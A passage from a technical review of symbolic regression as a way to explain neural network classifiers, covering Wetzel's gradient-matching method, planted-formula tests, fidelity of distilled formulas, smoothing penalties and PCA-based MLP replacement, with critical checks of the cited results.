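The survey model gives this formula a readability of about 70, or 65 if the two tangents count as consecutive despite the subtraction between them. These figures are approximate because the survey included sines and cosines but no tangents. They are close to the 73.5 for the MNIST formulas. The survey measured whether people could calculate with a formula and describe its behaviour. The variables in its formulas had no meaning, so it couldn't measure whether a formula makes sense as a statement about its subject.

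The language model kept only tan(age), with the explanation that the tangent can capture steep changes in the effect of age. Cheng and colleagues further suggest that children get priority in a rescue, older people may have trouble moving, and the chance of survival changes sharply in middle age. They call the feature a numerical projection of the "women and children first" doctrine.

This account is easy to follow, but it doesn't fit the formula or the data very well. If age is in years, the tangent of age repeats about every 3.14 years. It is 2.2 at age 20, −1.5 at 21, 0.0 at 22, 1.6 at 23 and −2.1 at 24. No rescue policy treats people so differently from one year of age to the next. The jumps would be further apart if the researchers had rescaled age first, but they don't mention doing so. The data set also records only who was transported, not who survived or was rescued.

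In an even shorter example from Cheng and colleagues, the language model proposed the feature X4 − X1, where X4 is a number code for a passenger's destination and X1 is a number code for the home planet. They interpret the difference as the relative risk of the journey, with larger values for more remote destinations. The formula has only three nodes and is easy to calculate, but its value depends on the arbitrary order in which the planets were numbered. They had rejected the product of the same two codes as "devoid of physical meaning", and that objection applies equally to the difference.

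## Tests in which the right formula is known

When nobody knows the real rule behind the data, people can easily invent a story to explain a formula such as tan(age). Researchers can avoid this by choosing a formula themselves, generating artificial data from it, training a network on those data, and checking whether a search recovers the formula.

If the search fails, the network may have learned something other than the planted formula, or the search may have missed what the network learned. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes these cases by running the same search on the trained network and on the planted formula itself. If the search succeeds only on the planted formula, the fault probably lies with the network.

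When the target is a number, recovering the formula now works very well on small problems. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, fit a network to each data set and work out a formula from the network's derivatives. They recovered all 120 equations in a standard set of physics formulas exactly, and about half with 10% noise in the target. Their program also used the physical units of every input, which ruled out many formulas in advance. Classification is harder, because a label only shows which side of a boundary an input is on.

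### Why a logit may have no short formula

A network trained to output a number has to get that number right, but a classifier only has to put each input on the correct side. Suppose an input is positive when g = x1² + 2x2² is greater than 1. The logit could be g − 1, but 5 × (g − 1) or g³ − 1 would give exactly the same labels. Wetzel therefore writes a two-class network as

F(x) = sigmoid(φ(g(x)))

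The sigmoid is the two-class version of the softmax. The function φ is whatever training produced. A formula fitted to the logit has to reproduce both g and φ, and φ may have no short formula even if g does.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* (2025), researchers trained a network to predict from a single number, b, whether an algebraic quantity is zero, then used PySR to fit a formula to the network's output. The decision boundary was simply around b = 80, but the fitted formula was the cube of a cosine that contained two more cosines, a sine, a square root and two logarithms.

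A formula fitted only to the decision boundary can also generalise better than one fitted to the full logit. In *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026), a polynomial fitted to a network's boundary reproduced all of the network's class predictions on three families of unfamiliar inputs, while a formula fitted to the full logit did not generalise to them.

### Parallel gradients

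To get around φ, Wetzel treats two functions as equivalent if they carry the same information. That is the case if f(x) = φ(g(x)) for some invertible φ, so that anyone who knows the value of one function can work out the other. Looking for φ separately for every candidate formula would be slow, but the chain rule offers a shortcut:

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) × ∇g(x)

Here ∇ is the gradient, and φ′ is the slope of φ, a single number at each input. A positive φ′ changes only the gradient's length, which Wetzel's fidelity measure ignores. For example, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, the gradient of x1² + 2x2² is (2, 2), and the gradient of (x1² + 2x2²)³ is (13.5, 13.5). Both become (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1.

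Wetzel's test is that, at every input in the data region,

∇f(x) / |∇f(x)| = ∇g(x) / |∇g(x)|

or both gradients are zero. The harder half of the proof shows that functions that pass this test are equivalent. It adds up the changes in f along a path from input a to input b:

f(b) − f(a) = ∫ ∇f · dx = ∫ φ′(g) dg

Because the gradients are parallel, the integral over the inputs becomes an integral over g alone. The change in f therefore depends only on the values of g at the two endpoints, and this dependence defines φ.

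The proof assumes that both functions have continuous slopes and that the data region is closed, bounded and free of holes. These conditions aren't enough. Let g be x² for x between −1 and 1, and let f be x² on the positive side and 2x² on the negative side. Their slopes always have the same sign, so f passes the test. But g is 1 at both ends, while f is 1 at one end and 2 at the other, so no φ can turn g into f. The proof also needs another condition, that for each value of g, the inputs with that value form one connected piece. A classifier could violate this if a class consists of separate clusters and the network scores each on its own scale.

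An invertible φ can be decreasing, which reverses the gradient. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, had already used parallel gradients to simplify regression problems, and they allowed the gradients to point in opposite directions. Wetzel's definition does not, so −g counts as the worst possible match for g. This does little harm in practice, since a search can return the formula with its sign flipped.

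The method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the labels and remove its final sigmoid, which leaves the logit.
2. Compute the logit's gradient at each training input and scale it to length 1. Wetzel leaves out inputs with probabilities below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there.
3. Use PySR's search engine to find a formula whose own scaled gradients are as close as possible to the network's.

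A constant has no slope, so this search can't find the threshold between the classes. A separate fit with one variable has to supply it.

### Wetzel's first six experiments

For each experiment, Wetzel drew 10,000 points at random, labelled them with a known rule and added 1% noise. The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Formulas could have up to 30 nodes and use arithmetic, sines and exponentials.

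For comparison, Wetzel ran the same search on the labels, without a network. This search minimised the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × T(x)), where y is the label (1 or −1) and T is the formula. The loss is zero for any input that the formula classifies correctly with a margin of at least 1.

| Experiment | Inputs | Planted rule | Formula found from gradients | Direct search succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
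| 1 | 2 | x1² + 2x2² > 1 | x1² + 2x2² | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | x1² + 3x1x2 + 2x2² > 5 | −0.712x1 + x2 | No |
| 3 | 3 | x1² + sin(x2 + x3) > 1 | x1² + sin(x2 + x3) | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | exp(x1 − x2) − πx3 > 1 | exp(x1 − x2) − 3.125x3, after rescaling | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | x1 exp(−0.5(x2² + x3²)) > 0.2 | x1 exp(−0.479(x2² + x3²)) | No |
| 6 | 6 | x1x2 / ((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²) > 1 | x1x2 − ((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²) | No |

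Wetzel considers four of the six gradient results exact in form and the other two, from experiments 2 and 6, very good approximations. The direct search found three of the six rules, including their thresholds, but found nothing meaningful for the other three.

In experiment 2, Wetzel divides the formula by 0.712 and squares it to get x1² + 2.81x1x2 + 1.97x2², which is close to the planted quantity. But squaring the formula as printed gives a middle term of −2.81x1x2, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. Even with a plus sign, the formula has a straight boundary, while the planted rule has a curved one. The two boundaries nearly coincide when both inputs are positive, because 0.712x1 + x2 stays between 1.56 and 1.59 along the planted boundary. The search therefore found a good local approximation of the planted rule. Squaring is also invertible only if the quantity being squared never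 changes sign.

Wetzel mentions squaring in experiment 4 as well, but it isn't needed there, because dividing by 0.32 already turns a coefficient of 1 into 3.125, which is within 1% of π.

The formula in experiment 5 is nearly exact, but it lies on a flat stretch of the Pareto front, where extra nodes barely reduce the error. PySR's default rule favors formulas at a sharp drop in error, so it probably would not have selected this one. Wetzel reports the formula on each front that is closest to the planted one, which is only possible when the planted formula is known.

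In Experiment 6, the search returned a difference where the planted rule has a ratio. Wetzel suggests that it found an approximation to the division. However, a positive ratio is above 1 exactly when the numerator minus the denominator is above 0, so the two formulas have the same boundary and give the same labels. The network may therefore have learned the difference rather than the ratio. If so, the search recovered the network's formula correctly. Running the search on the gradients of the planted ratio would help settle this.

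Labelling the training data with a known formula therefore determines only the classifier's decision boundary. Away from the boundary, the network can learn any quantity that gives the right labels.

Wetzel offers several reasons for the direct search's lower score. The gradient search can fit to every input, while the hinge loss is zero for inputs already safely on the correct side. The direct search also uses nodes to express the threshold, and the network may smooth out noise in the labels. The experiments don't show which of these matters most. If only recoveries of the planted form count, the gap is small, at four to three.

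An independent comparison favoured fitting labels over matching gradients. *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning*, which found the checkerboard formula by fitting labels, also tests gradient matching on the same grid of nine spins. The researchers fix the formula as a weighted sum of all 36 products of two spins, fit only the weights, and calculate the rank correlation between each fitted formula and the quantity physicists use to identify the phase.

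| Fitting target | Checkerboard phase | Striped phase | Polarised phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.944 |
| Gradients with respect to the spins | 0.868 | 0.912 | 0.003 |
| Gradients with respect to the experiment's settings | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.980 |

Spins take only two values, so a gradient with respect to a spin describes inputs that never occur, and the data region does not satisfy Wetzel's assumptions. Embedding coordinates vary continuously, so gradient matching may work better on them than it did here. The last row shows that which variables the gradient is taken over can matter more than the choice between gradients and labels.

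### Two features that both predict the label

In Wetzel's experiment 7, the network takes four inputs. In one class, x1x2 and x3x4 are both above 1, and in the other, both are below 1. The data contain no mixed cases, so the network can predict the label from either product alone.

The direct search on the labels returned x1x2, while the gradient search on the network returned x1x2 + x3x4. The network's logit correlated very weakly with either product alone but very strongly with their sum, so the gradient search had identified what the network used.

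Both formulas can classify the training data perfectly. If both products are above 1, their sum is above 2, and if both are below 1, their sum is below 2. The formulas can disagree only when one product is above 1 and the other is below 1.

| x1x2 | x3x4 | Class according to x1x2 > 1 | Class according to x1x2 + x3x4 > 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | First | First |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Second | Second |
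| 1.2 | 0.3 | First | Second |

A formula fitted to the labels and presented as an explanation of the network would be wrong about half of its inputs. Neither its accuracy nor its agreement with the network on data of the same kind would reveal the error. The formulas of Khorshidi and colleagues could have the same problem, because they were also fitted to true labels, and an embedding has many more overlapping features than this example.

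Wetzel concludes that replicating a network is not the same as interpreting it. Experiment 7 supports a narrower claim, because the direct search didn't use the network's outputs. Fitting a formula to the logits might also have recovered the sum, since x1x2 alone would have matched them poorly. The experiment is strong evidence against using true labels to explain a network, but it doesn't show that gradients are better than logits.

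Networks can also consistently learn one such feature over others. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel (2025) trained networks to recognise matrices that differ only by a change of basis. Such matrices have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the same determinant. The networks tended to learn the trace. To make them learn the determinant, the researchers had to give all the matrices the same trace.

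### High R² without the right formula

Abroshan and colleagues tested their method on four known functions of two variables. They fitted formulas directly to the functions' values, without training a network, so any error comes from the search or from the kinds of formula it allows. They compared it with ordinary genetic programming and with the two methods based on Meijer G-functions, one from Alaa and van der Schaar and the other from Crabbe and colleagues. The table gives the mean R² for each. Here sinc(t) is sin(t)/t.

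| Method | exp(−3x0 + x1) | sin(x0x1) | x0x1 / (x0² + x1) | sinc(x0² + x1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroshan and colleagues | 0.996 | 0.962 | 0.895 | 0.952 |
| Alaa and van der Schaar | 0.273 | −2.039 | −5.461 | −0.263 |
| Crabbe and colleagues | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.878 | 0.937 |
| Crabbe and colleagues, polynomial version | 0.953 | 0.348 | 0.345 | 0.932 |
| Ordinary genetic programming | 0.658 | 0.988 | 0.256 | 0.886 |

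For exp(−3x0 + x1), the best result in the table, their method returned

0.854 × exp(−2.438 × sin(1.371x0 − 0.0318) + 0.684x1 / (0.016x1² + 0.204x1 + 0.426))

Abroshan and colleagues say that this correctly identifies the functional form. The outermost function is an exponential, as it should be, but inside it a sine replaces −3x0 and a fraction replaces x1. The method could have represented the exact answer, because its building blocks include polynomials.

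The difference matters outside a narrow range. At x0 = 0 and x1 = 1, the formula gives 2.66 and the true function 2.72. But at x0 = 2 and x1 = 0, the formula gives 0.31 and the true function 0.0025, because the sine has started to fall again. A reader would also wrongly conclude that the function oscillates in x0. If the true function were unknown, an R² of 0.996 would not reveal either problem.

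Adding variables did not reduce the accuracy of Abroshan and colleagues' method much. With eight variables, it had an R² of 0.958 on an exponential, 0.976 on a sine and 0.729 on a ratio. Ordinary genetic programming scored 0.248, 0.744 and 0.002 on the same functions. The results of Crabbe and colleagues' method depended heavily on the random seed. On one function of four variables, its R² was −0.008 with the default seed and 0.649 with another, and the comparison uses 0.649. Abroshan and colleagues say that symbolic methods, including their own, are not suitable for high-dimensional data such as images.

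### Polynomial roots

Some known rules for these tests come from mathematics. A quadratic ax² + bx + c has real roots when its discriminant, b² − 4ac, is at least zero. Cubics and quartics also have discriminants, but longer ones. Quintics, polynomials of degree five, have no general formula in radicals for their roots, but standard procedures can still count the real ones.

In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) used PySR to classify polynomials by their real roots. They fitted the formulas to the true labels and trained neural networks on the raw coefficients for comparison.

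| Degree | Accuracy of PySR's formulas | Accuracy of networks | What PySR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 99.3% | The exact discriminant rule in two of five trials |
| 3 | 94.4% | 98.5% | An accurate but complicated formula without the rule |
| 4 | 47.3% | 97.5% | A simple linear formula that failed |
| 5 | 53.5% | 84.3% | Complicated formulas without a readable rule |

The search thus failed to recover the rule beyond degree two, even when its accuracy was still high. Length is one likely reason. The quadratic discriminant takes nine nodes. For a cubic x³ + Ax² + Bx + C, the discriminant is

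A²B² − 4B³ − 4A³C − 27C² + 18ABC

which takes 39 nodes when written out with multiplications. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub kept the search depth, the operators and the computing budget fixed, and they note that a larger search might do better. Ibata and colleagues' perfect score on noiseless physics equations is another reason not to treat degree two as a general limit, although they had numerical targets and known units.

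Formulas that copied the networks might not have recovered the rules either. When Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub tested on coefficients up to ten times larger than those in training, the quartic network's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 83.1%, while decision trees given the exact discriminant as an input stayed at 100%. The network had approximated the rule within its training range, and a faithful formula would have copied that approximation.

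For quintics, the researchers also trained a network on 63 hand-made features and fitted a decision tree to its predictions. The tree's predictions matched the network's on 98.9% of test cases. The tree relied almost entirely on one feature, the number of times the polynomial's sign changes from one turning point to the next.

The best tree assigns five real roots to any quintic with at least two such changes. The known mathematics shows that this rule is wrong, which the tree's high fidelity did not reveal. A quintic with exactly two changes has only three real roots, and one with five distinct real roots has three changes. The tree may have picked up the mistake from the network, which had a balanced accuracy (average recall over the classes) of 87.0%.

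### From six inputs to a thousand

Wetzel's planted rules have two to six inputs, while the embeddings in Khorshidi and colleagues' study have 768 to 1,152 coordinates. A tree of 29 nodes with only two-input operators has 15 leaves. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ ways to fill those leaves from six inputs and about 2 × 10⁴³ from 768, before counting operators, constants or tree shapes. A search does not have to try them all, but success on Wetzel's rules is little evidence that a search would succeed on the embeddings.

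Tests with somewhat more inputs leave the question open. Patel and Wetzel recovered the known quantity in all 12 of their experiments, with up to 16 inputs, but the 16-input case was the trace of a 4 × 4 matrix, which is a plain sum of four entries. They too chose the formula closest to the known answer from each front. In some cases the network first learned only a polynomial approximation, which they corrected by widening the range of the training data. Nobody could tell that an embedding experiment needed this correction without already knowing the formula.

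*Explaining Deep Network Classification of Matrices* (2025) uses 73 inputs. The network's task was to recognise monotone matrices, whose inverses have no negative entries. PySR fitted formulas of at most ten nodes to the network's labels, coded as 1 and −1, and the one with the best trade-off was

0.9720 + 0.0331 / (1.5541 − |c0|)

where |c0| is the size of the determinant. The researchers classify a matrix as monotone when the formula is positive, and they reduce this to the condition that |c0| is below about 1.59. But the printed formula is also positive above 1.59. It is negative only between about 1.554 and 1.588, so it would call almost every matrix monotone. The search reduced 73 inputs to one, but the resulting formula does not express the rule that the researchers read from it.

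Embeddings further complicate gradient matching. Wetzel's first six experiments use independently drawn inputs that cover the whole range, whereas the coordinates of real embeddings can be strongly related. If two coordinates always rise and fall together, the training data don't determine how the network should respond when only one of them moves. Part of the gradient would then reflect chance features of training, and the search would try to match that part too.

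The second complication is that the network may not encode any quantity that a short formula can express. For example, if the teacher is a linear probe with evenly spread weights, no short formula can closely approximate its gradient, so failing to find one would be the correct result.

A planted test on real embeddings could separate these problems. Researchers could take ModernBERT's embeddings of the film reviews, label each review by whether d12 × d407 + 0.5 is positive, train a network on all 768 coordinates and see whether a search recovers the product. The labels would have nothing to do with sentiment, but the number of coordinates and the relationships among them would be the same as in the real task. None of the planted tests above used embedding coordinates.

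## Experiments that copy a trained network

When the teacher is a real network, nobody knows the right formula in advance, so the test is how closely a formula's outputs match the network's. Researchers have tried this on small tabular datasets, physics classifiers and blocks inside a language model. Nobody appears to have tried it on the logits that a text or image classifier computes from a frozen encoder's embedding, so the evidence for that case is indirect.

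### Small tables of data

Crabbe et al. and Abroshan et al. both used a standard data set on sailing yachts, where the task is to predict a hull's drag from six measurements of its shape and speed. Each team trained a small neural network and a support vector machine (an older type of model) on 80% of the rows, fitted formulas to the models' outputs, and tested both the models and the formulas on the remaining rows. The table gives the average R² over five random splits.

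| Study | Teacher | Teacher against true values | Formula against teacher | Formula against true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Neural network | 0.426 | 0.978 | 0.413 |
| 2020 | Support vector machine | 0.555 | 0.973 | 0.547 |
| 2023 | Neural network | 0.703 | 0.993 | 0.709 |
| 2023 | Support vector machine | 0.781 | 0.967 | 0.829 |

All four sets of formulas closely match their teacher networks, but the teachers aren't very accurate. The 2020 network accounts for less than half of the variation in drag. It has probably learned a fairly simple function, which would make it easier to copy than an accurate network. Both teams used the same software with its default settings, so the gap between their scores, 0.426 and 0.703, is surprising. The 2020 score has a standard deviation of 0.23 over the five splits, so the choice of rows may explain much of the difference.

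Abroshan and colleagues also ran the 2020 method on their teachers, where it scored 0.978 and 0.974. Neither method is clearly more faithful. Theirs is faster, taking 45 minutes on the network against 215 for the 2020 method, which has to evaluate Meijer G-functions that take one to four seconds each.

The 2020 formulas for the yacht data have only one to three terms, but each term applies a Meijer G-function, often one with no familiar form, to a weighted sum of all six inputs. Because the formulas are hard to read, Crabbe and colleagues approximate each one near a chosen input with a short, readable polynomial.

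In the last row of the table, the formulas predict drag better than the support vector machine they copy. Abroshan and colleagues suggest that the support vector machine overfits and the simple formulas don't. The improvement is useful for predicting drag, but the formulas can only improve on the support vector machine where they disagree with it, so the improvement is a copying error when the formulas are used to explain that model.

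### Smoother teachers

Copying often goes much worse than this. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on 20 regression data sets and used genetic programming to fit formulas to the networks' predictions. The formulas' R² against the true values ranged from 0.91 for the output of a power plant to 0.007 for cholesterol levels. Dhar and colleagues attribute the poor results to ordinary networks learning "spiky" functions, with many steep slopes that a short formula can't match.

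Their remedy is to train the teacher differently, by adding a penalty for steepness to its loss. They try two penalties. The Jacobian penalty uses the network's gradient at the training inputs:

loss = mean of (y − f(x))² + λ × mean of |∇f(x)|²

Here y is the true value, f(x) is the network's prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the prediction rises by 3 per unit of x1 and by 4 per unit of x2, the squared length of the gradient is 9 + 16 = 25. With λ at 0.01, the penalty for such an input is 0.25 before averaging.

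The Lipschitz penalty uses the network's weights instead:

loss = mean of (y − f(x))² + λ × (‖W1‖ + ‖W2‖ + ‖W3‖)

Each ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of one layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the three norms are 2, 3 and 0.5, the penalty is λ × (2 + 3 + 0.5) = 5.5λ, and the network's slope can't exceed 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 anywhere. The Jacobian penalty, by contrast, flattens the network only around the training data, so the network can stay steep elsewhere.

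Across 50 trials per data set, the formulas' average R² was 0.053 higher with the Jacobian penalty and 0.036 higher with the Lipschitz penalty. Both penalties raised the average on every data set, but three data sets accounted for more than half of the total Jacobian gain, and the median gain was only 0.028. Even with the Jacobian penalty, the formulas had an R² below 0.5 on 14 of the 20 data sets.

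The comparison may also favour the smoothed teachers. For every random seed, Dhar and colleagues tried eight values of λ and kept the model that did best on the training data, whereas an ordinary teacher has no λ to vary. If they reran the genetic search for each value, they had eight chances to find a good formula with smoothing and only one without it. The best of eight searches would usually beat a single search even if smoothing did nothing. The extra searches can't explain why the Jacobian penalty beat the Lipschitz penalty by 0.017, since both penalties had the same number.

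### What smoothing costs

Smoothing makes the teacher less accurate. Dhar and colleagues show by how much on two of the data sets, California house prices and concrete strength.

| Model | R², housing | Mean gradient length, housing | R², concrete | Mean gradient length, concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.771 | 34.94 | 0.843 | 4.17 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.628 | 0.71 | 0.733 | 1.03 |
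| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.559 | 0.39 | 0.621 | 0.43 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 0.425 | 0.14 | 0.480 | 0.15 |
| Formula fitted to true values | 0.427 | 0.63 | 0.097 | 1.86 |

Dhar and colleagues describe the teacher's drop in accuracy as a "small, controlled cost". At λ = 0.3, the setting they single out for house prices, the teacher's R² falls by 0.21, four times the formulas' average gain. The drop may have been smaller in the main experiment, where the search included values of λ down to 0.001, but they don't report which values it chose or how accurate those teachers were.

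The smoothed teacher is also a different network from the original. For house prices, its average gradient at λ = 0.3 is about 90 times smaller. The exact factor is doubtful, because the table's source gives the original network an average gradient of 34.94 but an approximate upper limit of 12.52 on its slope, and an average can't exceed the maximum. Measured by the upper limit, smoothing reduces the slope by a factor of 18. A formula that copies the smoothed network would badly underestimate how strongly the original responds to changes in its inputs.

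Whether this matters depends on which network is in use. If a company deploys the smoothed network and accepts the lower accuracy, the formula describes the model that makes the decisions. If the original stays in use, the formula also needs to be tested against the original's outputs. It might still match them well, since smoothing could help the search find a formula that fits both networks. The published results don't show whether it does, because they report gains in R² against the true values. Dhar and colleagues give no figures for how closely the formulas match either teacher.

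### Reducing the inputs first

All these data sets have far fewer inputs than an embedding has coordinates. Tan and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with the 28 layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes 1,536 numbers for each token, expands them to 8,960 and returns another 1,536. Searching for 1,536 formulas over 1,536 inputs is infeasible, so they shrank the problem with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original numbers with a few weighted sums, called components, that capture as much of their variation as possible.

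The replacement for one MLP works in three steps:

1. PCA reduces the 1,536 inputs to 32 components.
2. Eight formulas, which PySR has fitted to 6,000 sampled tokens, turn the 32 components into eight outputs.
3. A second PCA, run in reverse, expands the eight outputs to 1,536 numbers.

Tan and colleagues measure the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. The unmodified model has a perplexity of 10.79, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. The table shows how much the perplexity rises on test text. "Reduction only" means the original MLP still runs, but on inputs and outputs that have gone through the same PCA.

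| MLPs replaced | Formulas | Reduction only | MLP skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

For up to three MLPs, the formulas lower performance almost exactly as much as the reduction alone does. Tan and colleagues conclude that the reduction causes most of the loss and the formulas add very little to it.

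This result looks weaker when compared with the column for skipped MLPs. Removing one MLP raises perplexity by 0.57, and running it on reduced inputs and outputs raises it by 0.45. By this measure, the reduction alone removes four fifths of what the MLP contributes, and the formulas only have to copy the remaining fifth. A constant might recover part of that fifth, because reversing the PCA adds back the MLP's average output, and the experiment has no control for this. The result is therefore weak evidence that short formulas can copy a whole MLP.

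When four or more MLPs are replaced, the formulas give lower perplexity than the original MLPs under the same reduction. This may be because the formulas react less strongly to inputs that earlier replacements have distorted. If so, the perplexity is lower because the formulas behave differently from the MLPs, and it is not a sign of fidelity.

In one case, the formulas were clearly the problem. Tan and colleagues also replaced each MLP on its own, which raised perplexity by between 0.4 and 1.3 for 25 of the 28 layers. In the model's second layer, the reduction alone raised perplexity by 4.8, but the formulas raised it by 1,982. The researchers don't explain this. Their search allows reciprocals and exponentials, and either could produce enormous outputs for a few tokens.

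The method is somewhat useful for speeding up a model. With four MLPs replaced, the model processes 9.8% more tokens per second and uses 10.7% less memory, whether or not anyone reads the formulas. Reading them would be hard, because each of the 32 inputs is a weighted sum of 1,536 numbers. Reducing ModernBERT's 768 coordinates to 32 inputs in the same way would take 24,576 weights, not counting the formula itself, while a complete linear probe for two classes has 1,538 fitted numbers.

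PCA also ranks components by how much they vary, regardless of whether the teacher uses them. Suppose d1 and d2 are unrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the teacher's logit is d2. Reducing them to one component keeps d1 and discards d2. Standardising the coordinates first would prevent this particular problem, but a direction that combines many coordinates can still vary a lot without affecting the logit.

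### Classifiers whose inputs have names

Physicists often avoid the problem by starting from a few quantities they already understand. Particle colliders produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles that begin with either a quark or a gluon. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, looked for a formula that tells the two apart. They computed seven standard quantities for each simulated jet, trained a small network on them, and used PySR to copy the network's output. The formula they chose is

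score = 0.89 × tanh³(0.008 × C² / (D² × (C − 0.29)²) − 0.008 × S × r + 0.56 / n) + 0.061

A score near 1 means a quark. Here n is the number of particles in the jet divided by 100. S measures the variety of particle types, D measures how unevenly the particles share the jet's momentum, and C and r describe how the energy is spread out. The formula has a complexity of 26 and leaves out two of the seven quantities.

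The formula's AUC is 0.874, the same as the network's. At a threshold that accepts 30% of the quark jets, the formula wrongly accepts one gluon jet in 68, and the network accepts one in 72.

The formula was distilled from this small network, so its fidelity measures agreement with that network and not with ParticleNet-Lite, the classifier that the study set out to explain. ParticleNet-Lite works from the individual particles and has an AUC of 0.902. The small network learned from the true labels, so ParticleNet-Lite supplied none of its targets. Vent and colleagues show that ParticleNet-Lite's main internal directions correlate with quantities of this kind, which makes it plausible that both networks use similar information.

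Because the inputs are named measurements, a physicist can check the formula against theory. Gluon jets tend to contain more particles, and the term 0.56 / n does lower the score as n grows. The term with C is harder to justify. Its denominator is zero at C = 0.29. The tanh keeps the score finite, but any jet with C close enough to 0.29 scores about 0.95 almost regardless of its other measurements.

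Vent and colleagues also report five searches at the same complexity. All five formulas have an AUC of 0.874 and use the same five quantities, but they combine them in very different ways. One contains (C − 1.36) to the ninth power, and another contains a sum of two tanh terms. The choice of inputs therefore seems reliable, but physical interpretations of individual terms are not.

Equal AUCs don't imply equal fidelity, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks the jets. Some of the study's simpler formulas, which copy a network whose only input is the particle count N, show this.

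| Nodes | Formula | AUC | Mean squared error against the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.7 / N | 0.839 | 0.029 |
| 5 | tanh(850.9 / N²) | 0.839 | 0.0009 |
| 9 | 0.94 × tanh(21036 × (0.005 + 1/N)³) | 0.839 | 0.00004 |

All three formulas decrease as the number of particles, N, increases, so they rank the jets identically. The shortest gives 1.77 for a jet with ten particles, so its output can't be a probability for small jets. Three nodes are enough to rank jets by how quark-like they look, and another six are needed only to match the network's confidence.

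*TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* trains a network to find its own meaningful inputs. The data are snapshots of atoms on a grid, with each atom's state coded as +1 or −1. The network classifies each snapshot as coming from before or after a transition in how the atoms are arranged. Separate branches process small patterns of neighbouring atoms, and a penalty during training switches off the branches that aren't needed for the task. Each remaining branch computes a combination of averages that physicists already use, such as the average product of two neighbouring states.

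In one experiment, three branches survived, and the researchers used logistic regression rather than a genetic search to fit a quadratic formula to the network's predicted classes. On held-out snapshots, the formula agreed with the network 99.84% of the time, although the network was right only 93.54% of the time. There are only two classes, so the formula disagrees with the network whenever it doesn't repeat one of the network's errors. The two disagreed on 0.16% of the snapshots and the network was wrong on 6.46%, so the formula must have repeated at least 97% of the network's errors. This is unusually good evidence that the formula copies the network, because high accuracy alone could not produce it.

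Agreement drops to 98.30% when the formula uses only the main physical average from each branch. A weighted sum of two of those averages gives 96.53% agreement. The squared term in the longer formula helps mostly near the transition, where it cuts disagreement from about 3% to zero.

### Outside the training range

A second experiment with the same network tested formulas on inputs unlike the training data. In this experiment, only one branch survived, with output z, and PySR fitted formulas to the classifier's logit. The researchers then created three kinds of artificial snapshots (disordered, aligned and alternating), ran them through the network and compared the formulas with its outputs. The table gives R² for the formulas against the network's outputs.

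| Formula for the logit | Ordinary held-out snapshots | Disordered | Aligned | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.60z | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| −z² + 6.35z − 1.22 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| −1.55z² + 5.69z − 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| −0.419z³ − 1.73z² + 6.73z − 0.481 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A formula that fits ordinary snapshots better doesn't necessarily fit other snapshots better. The formula with an R² of 0.99 on ordinary snapshots does worse on the aligned ones than the formula with 0.50. Readers therefore can't tell from the first column alone which formula to trust.

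The researchers contrast these results with the perfect label agreement of the polynomial fitted only to the decision boundary, but label agreement and R² measure different things. The logit formulas still rank the aligned snapshots nearly as the network does, with a rank correlation of 0.95, so their labels may also be right, though the study doesn't report them.

The failures were much worse when the network estimated a number, the strength of a laser field. The formulas had R² values of 0.82 to 0.92 on ordinary snapshots but −6.3 to −7.1 on disordered ones, or −5.9 at best. One formula ranked the aligned snapshots in nearly the reverse of the network's order.

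The quark-gluon formula did better on a milder test. Vent and colleagues ran it on jets from Herwig, a simulator that models the formation of particles differently from the one that generated the training data. The formula's AUC fell from 0.874 to 0.801, and the small network's fell to 0.796. As expected of a faithful copy, the formula reproduced the network's sensitivity to the change of simulator as well as its ability to classify jets.

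If the aim is accuracy rather than fidelity to the teacher, a formula can even do better than the network outside the training range. Tan and colleagues trained a network on one path of the Lorenz system, a chaotic process governed by three short equations, and replaced part of the network with formulas. The original network predicted the training path better, but the version with formulas had a much lower error over 200 new paths. The search preferred short formulas, which was an advantage because the true equations are short. There is no reason to expect such a law for sentiment or newsgroup topics, so a formula that departs from its teacher on unfamiliar texts could just as easily be less accurate.

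### Copying the teacher or fitting the labels

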